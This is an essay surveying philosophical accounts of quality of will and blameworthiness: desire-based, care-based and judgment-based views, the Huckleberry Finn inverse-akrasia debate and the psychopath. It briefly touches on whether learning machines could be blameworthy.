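# Desire-based and other accounts of quality of will, and what they say about animals, corporations and machines

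## What quality of will is, and where different accounts locate it

An agent's quality of will is the good will, ill will or indifference that its conduct expresses towards other people or whatever else matters morally. Many philosophers hold that praise and blame respond to this, and not just to the benefit or harm the agent causes. They disagree about what the will consists of. Some locate it in what an agent wants, some in what it cares about (where caring involves the emotions, or a wider set of attitudes), and some in what it judges to be a reason. The choice seldom matters for ordinary adults, because people who want something usually also have feelings about it and think it worth pursuing. It matters a good deal for an agent that has some of these things and lacks others, as may be true of a person with a severe psychological impairment, a dog, a corporation or a machine that learns.

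*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) illustrates the idea with two people who step on your foot. Abegail does it only because somebody pushed her, while Babila does it because she wants to hurt you. The pain and everything else are the same. Once you learn why each of them did it, you will probably think Babila cruel and disapprove of her conduct, but you won't respond to Abegail that way. This difference seems fitting, since only Babila's act expresses something morally relevant about the person who did it. "Fitting" is narrower here than "justified all things considered". A manager might have good practical reasons to scold a blameless employee in front of an angry customer, but the scolding would still be unfitting, much like amusement at an unfunny joke.

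### Strawson's proposal

The classic statement of the idea is P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). Strawson took up the old question of whether anyone could deserve blame if determinism is true (roughly, if earlier causes fix everything that people do). Some philosophers defended blame and punishment by pointing out that they regulate behaviour in useful ways. Their opponents replied that usefulness is the wrong sort of basis for blaming anyone. Strawson thought the defenders had left out something vital, and he looked for it in the reactions of people who deal with each other directly, such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. He called these reactive attitudes.

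Strawson's own example resembles the stepped-on foot. Someone who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you may cause as much pain as someone who does it out of contempt or malice, but you will ordinarily feel a resentment in the second case that you do not feel in the first. Similarly, gratitude is called for when someone intends to benefit you out of goodwill, but not when the benefit is a side effect of an unrelated plan. Strawson concluded that these attitudes are reactions to the will that others show towards us. They rest on a demand for a certain degree of goodwill or regard, or at least for the absence of ill will and indifferent disregard, and what we demand varies with the relationship. We also make the demand on behalf of others, which gives rise to indignation, and of ourselves, which gives rise to feelings of obligation or guilt.

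Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, compares Strawson's point with Justice Holmes's remark that even a dog can tell a stumble from a kick. She suggests that the dog may register only whether it needs to fight or flee. People also care how they stand in the other person's world.

Resentment can give way for two kinds of reason, which philosophers now call excuses and exemptions. An excuse, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", changes how the injured person sees the act. Strawson stressed that it leaves the agent's standing untouched, because others may still demand goodwill from him and his attitude on this occasion turns out to have been consistent with that demand. Abegail has an excuse of this kind. An exemption, such as "he's only a child", changes how the injured person sees the agent, who is now seen as someone to whom the demand does not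 apply in the usual way. A toddler who stamps on your foot is exempt even if he meant to do it.

People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards an exempt agent. They ask how to manage, treat, train or avoid him. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson wrote that one can fight or negotiate with such an agent, but not quarrel or reason with him. To the extent that people see someone this way, they do not see him as a member of the moral community.

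Exemptions matter more than excuses for unusual agents. If a dog bites a visitor or a self-driving car hits a cyclist, saying that the visitor startled the dog or that a sensor failed offers an excuse. Excuses presuppose that the agent is the kind of thing from which one may demand goodwill, and most people doubt that dogs and cars are. Strawson's remarks on exemptions give only limited help here, because he was writing about human beings and his exempting conditions seem to cover two different situations. An agent might have no will of the relevant sort to express, or it might express ill will but be unable to take part in the relationships in which people make demands of each other. Strawson's example of a person "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense" could fit either description.

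### Attributability, answerability and accountability

According to David Shoemaker (2014) in *Qualities of Will*, Strawson's suggestion was attractive because it offered a single explanation, in terms of the quality of people's wills, both of all our responses to them and of why they sometimes escape those responses. Shoemaker came to think that the suggestion needs amending. As Matthew Talbert (2016) explains in *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of Shoemaker's 2015 book of the same name, the problem is that some people can show good or ill will yet strike others as fit for some responses and unfit for the rest. Shoemaker's examples include people with dementia, depression or mild intellectual disabilities. If responsibility were a single thing, it would be hard to see how anyone could have it for the purposes of contempt but not anger.

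Gary Watson's 1996 paper "Two Faces of Responsibility" distinguishes two senses of responsibility. As Neil Levy summarises it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (2005), a person is responsible in the attributability sense if her action expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is responsible in the accountability sense if others may fairly apply sanctions to her because of it. Attributability makes it fitting to evaluate the agent, for instance as cruel, cowardly or generous, while accountability makes it fitting to resent her, make demands of her or punish her. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) describes Watson's distinction as one between being responsible, which concerns the agent's connection with her action, and holding responsible, which concerns her possible dealings with her moral community.

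It is open to dispute whether a negative evaluation alone counts as blame, but ordinary speech allows it. Altehenger and colleagues adapt an example from Miranda Fricker in which two people discuss a coming strike in France. One thinks the lorry drivers are at fault because they are greedy, and the other thinks the management is at fault because it is stingy. Both blame somebody, though neither needs to be angry.

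Shoemaker adds answerability, the sense in which one can properly ask an agent for the reasons behind her conduct. On Talbert's summary, each sense of responsibility has its own object and its own pair of emotions:

- Attributability concerns the quality of an agent's character, and the responses to it are forms of admiration and disdain.
- Answerability concerns the quality of her judgment, and the responses belong with pride and regret. It requires that one can sensibly ask why she did this *instead of* something else, so she must have been able to see what counted in favour of the alternative.
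- Accountability concerns her regard for others, and the responses are forms of gratitude and anger. It requires a capacity for empathy, because anger of this kind demands that the offender take up the injured person's point of view.

One example shows how all three differ. Suppose a woman with a mild intellectual disability mocks a friend's stammer and makes him cry. Shoemaker doubts that it is fitting to criticise her for poor moral judgment, because her judgment is impaired. But he thinks it may be entirely fitting to demand that she feel what she has done, because this does not rely on judgment and she seems well able to do it. She may then be accountable for the remark without being answerable for it. Whether the remark is attributable to her depends on its source. If it grew out of a settled contempt for weakness, it reveals her character. If she blurted it out on a whim, it shows a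 lack of regard for her friend but, on Shoemaker's view, nothing about what she is like in general.

Some attributionists reject the whole division. Attributionists think an agent is responsible for any act or attitude that is attributable to her in the right way. According to Altehenger and colleagues, Talbert and Angela Smith hold that this is the only kind of responsibility. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), Smith uses the labels differently. She calls the one kind answerability, and she denies that attributability without answerability is responsibility at all. In her view, one could in principle ask a person to justify anything that reflects on her morally. Nobody is responsible for her height, because the question "why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation.

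Smith and Shoemaker disagree partly about cases of love. The mother of a serial killer may go on caring for her son even though she judges him worthless. Shoemaker holds that her care rests on no evaluative reasons, so it would be pointless to demand any, but that it still reflects on who she is. Smith replies that such attachments do rest on reasons, even if the mother does not endorse those reasons on reflection. A woman who gave the same son up for adoption at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel this way, which suggests that the mother's history with her son helps justify her care. Smith concedes that she cannot prove this and that examples will not settle the dispute.

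Smith puts more weight on a different argument. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of how a sufferer treats other people, so on Shoemaker's test it ought to be attributable to him. But someone who calls Joe a coward for never visiting an injured friend will take the word back on learning that Joe has a severe form of the disorder. Smith infers that even words like "coward" presuppose answerability. She acknowledges a weakness in this argument in a footnote. The sufferer's fears also appear to embody judgments (mistaken ones, about contamination), so her own theory needs to show that the fears are not connected to his judgment in the way that matters.

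The disagreement is easier to see in the case of accountability. In one of Shoemaker's stories, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, although she dislikes them and has dropped hints for years, and she is quietly disappointed in him. In another, he has been having affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker sees two kinds of responsibility in these stories, while Smith sees two failings of very different seriousness. Smith imagines that the Martha of the first story one day loses her temper and tells George, with real resentment, what she thinks of his flowers. Nothing about George has changed, so it would be odd if her resentment made him responsible in a new sense.

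### Desires, cares and judgments

The claim that blame responds to the will doesn't explain what the will is. We can add a third person to the pair at the beginning, a man in a hurry who sees your foot, realises he is about to tread on it, and does so because stepping round it would take a second. He has no wish to hurt you. He shows moral indifference, which is a lack of good will without ill will, and each family of accounts describes this lack differently.

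Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder defend the desire-based account in their 2014 book *In Praise of Desire*. On their view, to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, that is, for its own sake. Good will is an intrinsic desire for what is in fact right or good, and ill will is an intrinsic desire for what is wrong or bad. A person is blameworthy for a wrong action to the extent that the action manifests ill will or an absence of good will. Blame therefore does not require ill will, although praise does require good will. The man in a hurry is blameworthy because he has no intrinsic desire, or too weak a one, that other people be spared pain. The desires must be "correctly conceptualized", which means that the agent desires the right or good under the concepts in which the true moral theory would state it, for example as relieving suffering. Arpaly and Schroeder do not say which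 moral theory is true. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they differ from most recent defenders of desire in not requiring that the agent approve of the desire, or that the agent would approve of it if fully rational. They also have a theory of what intrinsic desires are, which ties them to learning from reward.

On care-based accounts, blame also tracks what an agent cares about, but caring is not just desiring. For Shoemaker, caring is a disposition to have certain emotions. The man in a hurry does not care about you in the sense that your pain would leave him unmoved. (Shoemaker's notion of will also includes judgment and regard.) Chandra Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, treats caring as a more complex state. Suppose Katya wants to catch a bus to get to a class, wants the class for a medical degree, and wants the degree to become a competent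 doctor, all because she cares about people in need. This care motivates her for its own sake, as an intrinsic desire would, but it also brings feelings, a tendency to judge its object valuable, and a commitment to go on caring. Sripada illustrates the commitment with a pill that would erase the attitude. Katya might shrug at a pill that removed a passing desire, but she would feel the prospect of losing her concern for the sick as a loss, even if she had decided on balance to take the pill. Sripada calls his theory a deep self theory because he takes a person's cares to make up the self that her actions can express.

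On judgment-based accounts, the will consists of what an agent judges, or is disposed to treat, as a reason. The man in a hurry treats your pain as no reason to step round, or as a weaker reason than the second he saves. T. M. Scanlon, Smith, Hieronymi and Talbert all hold versions of this view. Smith holds that a person is responsible for something if and only if it bears a rational connection to her evaluative judgments. That covers attitudes, patterns of attention and many unintended omissions as well as deliberate acts. The judgments need not be conscious. Someone with sincerely egalitarian opinions may still find herself taking a stranger's race as a reason not to trust him, and Smith thinks one can properly ask her to defend that reaction. Hieronymi similarly holds that an attitude such as a belief or an intention embodies a person's answer to a question, so she can be asked to answer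 for it. Scanlon's later work is harder to place because, as Smith notes, by 2008 he had shifted his emphasis from sensitivity to judgment to the significance of a person's attitudes for her relationships.

The distinction between cares and judgments is substantive. Sripada describes a man who judges, even in his calmest moments, that sex is sinful, but whose judgment reflects his puritanical upbringing rather than where he really stands. A theory that locates the self in judgments needs a criterion for which judgments count, and Sripada doubts that anyone has a satisfactory one. The problem is most serious for theories that rely on a person's considered judgments. Smith has more ways to respond, because she denies that avowed beliefs settle what someone treats as a reason.

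| Account | What good or ill will consists of | What an agent must be capable of |
|---|---|---|
| Desire-based (Arpaly and Schroeder) | Intrinsic desires for what is right or good, or for what is wrong or bad | Wanting things for their own sake |
| Care-based, emotional version (Shoemaker) | Cares, understood as dispositions to have certain emotions | Emotion |
| Care-based, wider version (Sripada) | Cares, understood as a syndrome of several dispositions | Intrinsic motivation, commitment, evaluative judgment and feeling |
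| Judgment-based (Scanlon, Smith, Hieronymi, Talbert) | What the agent takes to be a reason | Treating considerations as reasons, consciously or not |

The right-hand column shows why philosophers who write about machines have favoured the desire-based account. Altehenger and colleagues adopt it partly because they do not want to claim that present or near-future AI systems have emotions or make normative judgments. They add that if such systems did have emotions or make such judgments, the rival accounts would also suggest that the systems can be blameworthy.

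### Views that also require control

None of these accounts, as stated, mentions control over one's own will. If Babila wants to hurt people, it does not matter on the desire-based account how she came by the desire or whether she could have got rid of it. The same goes for a callous pattern of feeling or a callous view of what counts as a reason. Many philosophers think this leaves out something essential. *Praise and Blame*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a broadly Kantian view on which blame addresses a person as the one who freely chose her deed. Aristotle argued that people of settled bad character can be blamed because they could once have chosen not to become vicious. But the entry points out that many vices form in childhood, before people can deliberate well, so a badly brought-up person may never have had that choice.

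Levy also argues, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Blameworthy*, that attributionist accounts cannot make room for the fairly strict conditions on what a person must know to be responsible, and that accounts which make responsibility depend on choice can. Sripada denies that a theory like his needs a separate knowledge condition. A driver who reverses over a kitten, blamelessly unaware that it was asleep behind the car, is not responsible for its death. On Sripada's view, this is because an act done in such ignorance does not express the driver's self.

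R. Jay Wallace argues that it is fair to hold someone to moral demands only if she has the general power to grasp moral reasons and govern her conduct by them. He does not require that she could have acted otherwise on the particular occasion, but other fairness theorists also require that she had a fair opportunity to avoid the wrong. *Holding others responsible* records Smith's objection to framing the debate in terms of fairness at all. Watson's distinction suggests a compromise. He ties the requirement of a fair opportunity to accountability, because sanctions burden the person who bears them and so it makes sense to ask whether she had a fair chance of avoiding them. Someone who accepts this can grant that it would be unfair to punish Babila if she never had a chance to become kinder, and still hold that she stepped on your foot out of cruelty.

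## Huckleberry Finn: the case for locating good will in desire

The best-known argument for locating good will in desire starts from an episode in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a white boy running away from an abusive home, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone he grew up with, Huck thinks that helping a slave escape is a kind of theft. In the retelling in *Moral Worth* (Arpaly 2002), Huck looks hard for an excuse to keep quiet but finds none. He asks himself what Jim's owner, Miss Watson, ever did to deserve such treatment, and he resolves to turn Jim in. He sets off in a canoe and meets two slave hunters, but he can't get the words out. He tells them that the man on the raft is white, and he keeps them from checking by making them believe that the man is his father and has smallpox. Then he berates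 himself for his weakness and decides that he may as well give up on being good.

Jonathan Bennett introduced the episode to moral philosophy in 1974. On the common reading, which Hirji (2024) describes, Huck's friendship with Jim leads him to see Jim as human like himself, despite a bad moral education, and his action is morally impressive. If this reading is right, someone can show good will in doing what he sincerely believes to be wrong, so his good will can't consist of his moral opinions.

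### Inverse akrasia

Akrasia is acting against one's own judgment of what it would be best to do, all things considered. The usual examples are people who eat, drink or spend more than they think they should. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) pointed out that the judgment, rather than the action, may be mistaken. In inverse akrasia, the agent acts against her judgment and does something better than what she judged best.

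Inverse akrasia doesn't always deserve praise. A would-be assassin who loses his nerve has done the right thing akratically, but only out of fear. Bennett thought Huck acted out of mere sympathy, which he took to be a feeling rather than a moral judgment. Arpaly thinks a boy who just couldn't bear the sight of a man in chains would have done something good by accident. But she reads Huck as a boy whose daily experience of Jim contradicts his official opinions. Jim shares Huck's language, his superstitions and much of his ignorance, and what Huck keeps noticing gives him the impression that Jim is a person like him. At one point he finds himself apologising to Jim, which would make no sense if he really saw him as less than human. He never reasons about any of this, but he can't turn Jim in largely because he has come to see him as a person, and that is a good moral reason whether or not he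 knows it.

Huck's case counts against what Arpaly and Schroeder call "Real Self" views, many of which were inspired by Harry Frankfurt's work of the early 1970s. Roughly, these views hold that an action expresses who a person is only if it comes from a privileged part of her, such as her reflective reason or her desires about which desires to act on. Huck's reflective reason favours turning Jim in, and he would like to be a boy who could do it. On a Real Self view, then, his reluctance gets in his way, much like an unwilling addict's craving, and it's hard to see why anyone should admire him for it.

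A defender could say that we praise people for good inclinations only because they have trained themselves to have them. Arpaly replies that Huck has done no such training. She adds more ordinary examples, such as the student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his classmates. Most of us think that he is a good person who is bad at abstract thought, and that his good deeds aren't just luck.

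Arpaly and Schroeder proposed the "Whole Self" in place of a privileged part of the self. On this view, how far an action reflects who someone is depends on how well its motives are integrated into her whole personality. Motives are better integrated the deeper they are and the less they conflict with her other deep beliefs and desires. This is still a theory of the self, but by 2002 Arpaly had a simpler formula. A person deserves praise for doing the right thing if she did it for the reasons that make it right, and more praise the stronger the moral concern that led her to act. Arpaly took this concern to be a form of intrinsic desire.

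### Good will, ill will, praise and blame

*In Praise of Desire* turns this into the full desire-based account, whose exact definitions rest on a view about acting for reasons. An intrinsic desire rationalizes an action when the action makes sense in the light of that desire and the agent's beliefs, and the agent acts because it does. "Rationalize" carries no suggestion here of making excuses after the fact. The definitions then run as follows:

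- **Good and ill will.** Good will is complete if the agent intrinsically desires the right or good as a whole, and partial if she desires some part of it. Ill will divides in the same way. In each case the desire must be correctly conceptualized.
- **Praise.** A person is praiseworthy for a right action to the extent that the action manifests her complete or partial good will, through being rationalized by it.
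- **Blame.** A person is blameworthy for a wrong action to the extent that the action manifests ill will, through being rationalized by it, or manifests the absence of complete or partial good will.

An absent desire can't rationalize anything in the ordinary way, so the requirement is roughly that its absence helps explain why the agent acted as she did.

"Complete" and "partial" describe what someone desires, not how strongly she desires it. Suppose the true moral theory contains just two basic duties, to relieve suffering and to keep promises. Someone who wants to do both for their own sake has complete good will, even if the desire is weak. A nurse who badly wants to relieve suffering but cares nothing about promises has strong but partial good will. A man who wants his neighbour to suffer has partial ill will, since he wants something bad but not everything bad.

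Suppose the nurse's brother wants above all to do whatever his grandmother would approve of, and she happens to approve of all and only the acts that relieve suffering or keep promises. He will behave at least as well as his sister. But he desires the right thing under the wrong concept, so his desire is not good will. Arpaly makes a similar point about Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Even if some invisible hand ensured that the pursuit of profit always led to fair dealing, his acting well would still seem accidental. She compares him to a reader who picks up *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel.

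In the book, Arpaly and Schroeder suggest that Huck is praiseworthy because he intrinsically desires that everyone be treated with respect. He may also intrinsically desire to uphold Miss Watson's property rights, but this doesn't count against the act, because he doesn't act on that desire. The verdict depends on this reading of his motives. If he had acted only from a desire never to hand a friend over to the authorities, he would also have protected a friend who was planning a murder, and his good deed would look more like the grocer's.

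Arpaly thinks that ill will makes a person more blameworthy for a given wrong than indifference does, other things being equal. A woman who is rude because she enjoys hurting people is worse than one who is letting off steam after a long day and is indifferent to the hurt she causes. But ill will isn't always worse than indifference. Someone indifferent enough to kill for profit is much worse than a boss who enjoys unnerving his staff.

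Strength of desire sets the degree of praise or blame. Arpaly compares a woman who goes on helping others through a severe depression with one who helps only while her own life is going well. Both act for moral reasons, but the first cares more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 3 units of concern to be charitable on a good day and 8 in the depths of grief. Someone who is charitable in grief shows that she has at least 8. Someone who fails in grief shows only that she has less than 8, which is true of most decent people, while someone who fails on a good day shows that she has less than 3. This is how stress can be a partial excuse without any appeal to control. Arpaly applies the idea to people who did not hide Jews from the Nazis. Even if they were morally required to hide them, doing so took a degree of concern so rare that failing to do it shows hardly any indifference.

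The strength of Huck's concern also distinguishes him from a version of Joseph Goebbels that Arpaly imagines. Goebbels recorded in his diaries that he sometimes felt compassion for the victims of his regime, which he attributed to fatigue and stress and overcame quite easily. Arpaly imagines that one evening he is too tired to resist it and, against his own judgment, lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acts for the same reason as Huck, he deserves almost no credit, because his compassion moves him only when he is exhausted, whereas Huck's concern for Jim is strong enough to move him without exhaustion.

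### How the rival accounts read the case

Judgment-based accounts can also explain why Huck deserves praise. On these accounts, he treats Jim's humanity as a reason not to betray him, although he doesn't believe that it is one. Huck's conscious opinions are worse than the reasons he acts on, the reverse of Smith's sincere egalitarian, who distrusts a stranger because of his race. A review of *Unprincipled Virtue*, the book in which Arpaly developed her argument, says that Huck responds to the right moral reasons but can't represent them as moral reasons, a description that a judgment theorist could accept. Arpaly kept a similar formula in a later book, *Merit, Meaning, and Human Bondage*, which, according to a review, defines good will as responsiveness to moral reasons, whether or not the agent is aware of responding to them.

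Care-based accounts explain Huck's case just as well. Huck feels sick on his way to betray Jim, as we'd expect if he is disposed to feel for Jim in the way Shoemaker's account requires. On Sripada's wider account, we would consider how Huck would feel about a pill that erased his attachment. When his conscience troubled him most, he might decide to take it, but he would surely feel that he was losing something. *Huck Finn the Inverse Akratic* (2008) draws on the psychologist Martin Hoffman to argue that Huck's empathy is more than squeamishness, because empathy is tied to a principle of justice. According to *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, cases like Huck's are often cited in support of a family of theories on which conduct is a person's own if it reveals what she truly values and cares about, whether or not she endorses it.

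Huck's case refutes views that locate good will in explicit moral belief or reflective endorsement. It doesn't decide between the other three accounts, because Huck wants Jim to be free, has feelings about it and treats Jim's humanity as a reason. To separate the accounts, we would need an agent who had one of these without the others. Arpaly treats a person's emotions, what she notices and what she is moved to do as fairly reliable signs of how much she cares about something. A care theorist can agree and add that the emotions are part of the caring.

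Arpaly and Schroeder have other arguments for desire, but these have limits too. One, which Koi explains in *Review of In Praise of Desire*, starts from the fact that we choose to deliberate. If we always had to deliberate before acting for a reason, we would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. Something other than deliberation must therefore get us started, and they think it is intrinsic desire. This argument counts against the view that we act for reasons only when we have consciously weighed them, but not against Smith's view, since he holds that the relevant judgments need not be conscious.

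Arpaly also argues against defining care as endorsement with some emotional backing. Lisa may care deeply about Todd while believing that she shouldn't, or without realising that she does. Defining care as strength of feeling at a given moment works no better, since a thirsty person may feel her desire for a soda more intensely than her concern for her friends. These examples are strong objections to the simplest care-based views. They are weaker objections to Shoemaker, who speaks of dispositions to feel, and to Sripada, who allows someone to judge on balance that she would be better off without one of her cares.

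### Wanting to do right as such

Huck wants to save Jim, but not *because it is right*. Philosophers who agree that good will doesn't depend only on explicit belief still disagree about whether it requires that motive. Michael Smith distinguishes wanting to do what is right under that description from wanting the things that are in fact right, such as for a hungry person to eat. Desire-based accounts identify good will with the second kind of desire.

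Arpaly's paper opens with Emma Bovary, the heroine of Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*, who recovers from a long illness brought on by the end of an affair and takes up good works. She sews clothes for the poor, sends firewood to women in childbirth and feeds tramps in her kitchen. She seems to do these things only because they are moral. Yet she loses interest in orphans as soon as another lover comes along, and Flaubert describes her charity as a form of self-indulgence. Arpaly thinks Emma is in love with the romance of morality, and that keeping the women warm isn't exactly what she wants.

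A defender of the desire to do right can deny that Emma acts from that desire, since she may want to *feel* good rather than *do* good. This reply is harder to make about Ron, another of Arpaly's characters, an extremist who sincerely believes that it is wrong to kill Jews but not wrong to kill anyone else. He would very much like to kill Tamara, and he holds back only because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He does the right thing out of a desire to do the right thing, but he deserves no credit for it, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why he shouldn't kill her.

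The same argument implies that sincerity alone does not count in favor of people who serve a bad cause. But Arpaly thinks they may also have better motives. She cites Hans Miklas, a character in Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, who joins the Nazis early on, partly out of hatred and partly because he associates them with social justice and an end to corruption. When the regime turns out to be more corrupt than what came before, he denounces it in public, knowing that this will destroy him. He deserves credit for his desire for justice, which was real all along, rather than for his devotion to the party.

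Opponents of this view object that someone with a good desire may do the right thing only by luck. Barbara Herman, a Kantian, argued that an act has moral worth only if the agent's interest in doing right makes it no accident that the act is right. Someone who just wants to be helpful will help a stranger carry a heavy painting out of a museum, even if the stranger is stealing it. Paulina Sliwa therefore holds that moral worth requires both a desire to do what is right and knowledge of what is right. On her account, Ron's act lacks moral worth because he lacks that knowledge, but she has to accept that Huck's act lacks it too, however good his heart may be.

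Zoë Johnson King reaches the same verdict in "Accidentally Doing the Right Thing" (2020). As Holton explains in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Johnson King's argument rests on the principle that if you have no idea you are performing a certain type of act, you perform it by accident. Huck has no idea that he is doing the right thing, so he does it by accident, and nobody earns moral credit for doing the right thing by accident.

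Holton thinks the principle is false. To turn without skidding, a cyclist has to lean, and she starts the lean by briefly turning the handlebars the *wrong* way. Most cyclists don't know they countersteer like this, but they learned to do it and do it reliably, so it can hardly be an accident. The example refutes the principle as stated, but it doesn't show that Huck resembles the cyclist. As Holton points out, countersteering happens too fast to notice, whereas Huck notices that he has failed to turn Jim in.

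Those who side with Arpaly can give a different account of what makes a right act non-accidental. Julia Markovits, in "Acting for the Right Reasons" (2010), holds that an act has moral worth when the reasons that move the agent are the reasons that make the act right. Huck passes this test and Ron fails it. The helper at the museum also fails, at least if stealing the painting is wrong, because then she has done no right act to get credit for. *One Desire Too Many* adds that people who argue from accidents misunderstand how moral worth relates to the kind of luck they have in mind. Donating to Oxfam is right because it relieves famine. A donor who cares only about the rightness of donating treats the hungry people as secondary, and the argument from accidents gives no reason to count her desire as part of virtue.

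I think this reply succeeds against the claim that *only* a desire to do right can earn praise, but it leaves open whether such a desire is also worth having. Arpaly concedes that Huck would be a better person if he had better principles. People who can't tell their virtues from their vices are liable to try to make themselves worse. Some good acts, such as voting for the right candidate, are also very hard to do without thinking well about morality.

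### Does Huck believe he is doing wrong?

All this assumes that Huck is sure he ought to turn Jim in, and Holton denies that he is. Twain revised the episode to read aloud on the world tour he began in 1895. In the reading copy, Jim's trust unsettles Huck so much that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Huck then stops trying to decide and carries on only because he had already resolved to. If so, he has no settled judgment to act against when he meets the slave hunters, and he isn't akratic. He is weak-willed only in the everyday sense that he fails to stick to a plan.

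In another passage, written for the South African leg of the tour, Huck tells his conscience that it doesn't know right from wrong, since it would have kept him awake whichever way he had acted. Holton takes this to show that Huck already recognises the pull of friendship as a moral one, because otherwise betraying Jim would not have troubled his conscience. Arpaly and Schroeder see something rarer than inverse akrasia in Huck, who on their view acts for a moral reason without being aware of it. Holton calls this moral blindsight, by analogy with people with blindsight, who can respond to things in front of them that they report not seeing.

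Arpaly and Markovits have both said that what Twain meant doesn't matter, so long as a boy like the one they describe is possible. Holton replies that our admiration for Huck comes from reading many pages about the boy Twain wrote, and we can't assume that we would still admire him if his psychology were different. He also doubts the other stock examples. Neoptolemus, in Sophocles' play *Philoctetes*, tricks a man out of his bow and then gives it back, but he knows throughout that the trick is dishonourable. Oskar Schindler, as Holton reads Thomas Keneally's book about him, always saw his rescues as morally required. Matilde Liberti also questions the standard view of Neoptolemus and Huck, and argues in *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) that they are better seen as cases of moral incapacity.

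Huck faces a second crisis later in the novel, where he does more than fail to speak. As a post on OUPblog recounts, he believes that people go to hell for acting as he has acted towards Jim, remembers Jim's kindness, and declares, "All right, then, I'll GO to hell". This looks like a decision made with full awareness of what he takes to be the moral facts. Holton thinks we should understand it in much the same way as the first crisis, though he doesn't argue the point at length.

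I think Holton's reading weakens the evidence for desire-based accounts more than the accounts themselves. He allows that moral blindsight is possible but thinks it is rare, partly because people like to think well of themselves and partly because sympathy inclines us towards the matching moral belief, much as seeing something inclines us to believe it is there. His reading doesn't rescue the Real Self views either, because a Huck who can't tell right from wrong has not reflectively endorsed helping Jim, and readers admire him anyway. It also counts against Sliwa's requirement, since a boy this confused hardly *knows* that he is doing right. But if sympathy and moral belief are as closely connected as Holton thinks, it will be harder to find human cases in which good will is purely a matter of desire.

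### What reviewers of the book objected to

In *Comments on In Praise of Desire*, Badhwar (2016) questions whether Arpaly and Schroeder's theory favors desire as much as they claim. They say that they side with Appetite, the power to set ends, against Reason, the power to grasp the world in concepts. But on their definition, good will requires the agent to conceive of the right or good as the true moral theory does, so Badhwar asks in what sense they have sided with Appetite. They can reply that the concepts supply the content of the desire, and that someone who had the concepts without the desire would have no good will. Still, the requirement brings their view closer to its judgment-based rivals, and not every agent who wants nice things for others will be able to meet it.

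Koi raises a worry about where desires come from. Arpaly and Schroeder identify intrinsic desires with states of the brain's reward system, which can pick up new desires from whatever surroundings a person is in. Many philosophers would want to distinguish a person's authentic desires from those her circumstances have imposed on her, but nothing in the reward system marks the difference. Koi suggests that Arpaly and Schroeder could accept this consequence and say that the distinction is superfluous.

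Addiction is the hardest case for them. They give the example of a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine. We judge this parent harshly, though perhaps not quite as harshly as one who did the same to watch a football match. The threshold reasoning doesn't adequately explain this difference. On that reasoning, the addict has a better excuse because it takes more concern to overcome a craving than a wish to see a game. But then a fan with an equally strong desire to see the match would have an equally good excuse, and he doesn't seem to.

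Arpaly and Schroeder answer that the addict's desire is weaker than it looks. Habit drives much of what addicts do, and the drug creates exaggerated expectations of reward. When those expectations are disappointed, the addict has cravings out of proportion to the underlying desire. Koi asks whether this answer would still hold if addiction turned out to depend more on a person's social surroundings than on her reward system. Another reviewer was not convinced by the point about habit or the point about cravings, arguing that cruelty is no more excusable when it is habitual and that a craving may simply be what a very strong unsatisfied desire is like. The reviewer suspected that we blame addicts less because they are struggling to control themselves against something unusually powerful. If so, blame depends on more than the desires an action manifests.

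## The psychopath: responsibility without moral understanding or feeling

Huck Finn responds to a moral reason without recognising it as one. The psychopath, as philosophers usually describe him, is nearly the reverse. He can recite the moral rules and is good at working out how to get what he wants, but other people's suffering doesn't matter to him and he feels no guilt about causing it. Suppose he robs a shop because he wants a beer and has no money, and he breaks the cashier's arm because she is slow to open the till. He knows that this hurts her, that it is illegal and that most people would be appalled, but he can't see her pain as a reason to stop.

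Some philosophers regard the psychopath as a paradigm of blameworthiness. Others think he lacks something that responsibility requires, but disagree about what. Baxter's *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath* mentions several candidates, including moral understanding, moral rationality, personhood and fully fledged reactive attitudes.

### How far real people fit the description

Most of this debate concerns an idealised psychopath. Dana Nelkin, who argued in 2015 that psychopaths are not blameworthy, stipulates someone who is generally rational but constitutionally unable to see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, accepts the same stipulation but argues that they are blameworthy. Clinicians usually use the term more loosely. They rely on the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, on which an assessor rates traits such as superficial charm,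 habitual lying, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. Sinnott-Armstrong notes in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that the scores form a continuum with a conventional cut-off.

It is unclear whether people with high scores on the checklist lack empathy. *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (2025) systematically reviewed 66 studies of people assessed with it and found little evidence of a deficit, according to the extracts in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*. The results that replicated most consistently were null results, and the significant ones seemed to depend on analyses that gave researchers a lot of freedom in how they treated their data. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) goes further and says that research has never corroborated any of the common claims about psychopaths. He denies that they are meaningfully more violent than other offenders. This is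 compatible with Sinnott-Armstrong's claim that they commit a very large share of violent crime, because Sinnott-Armstrong is comparing them with the general population.

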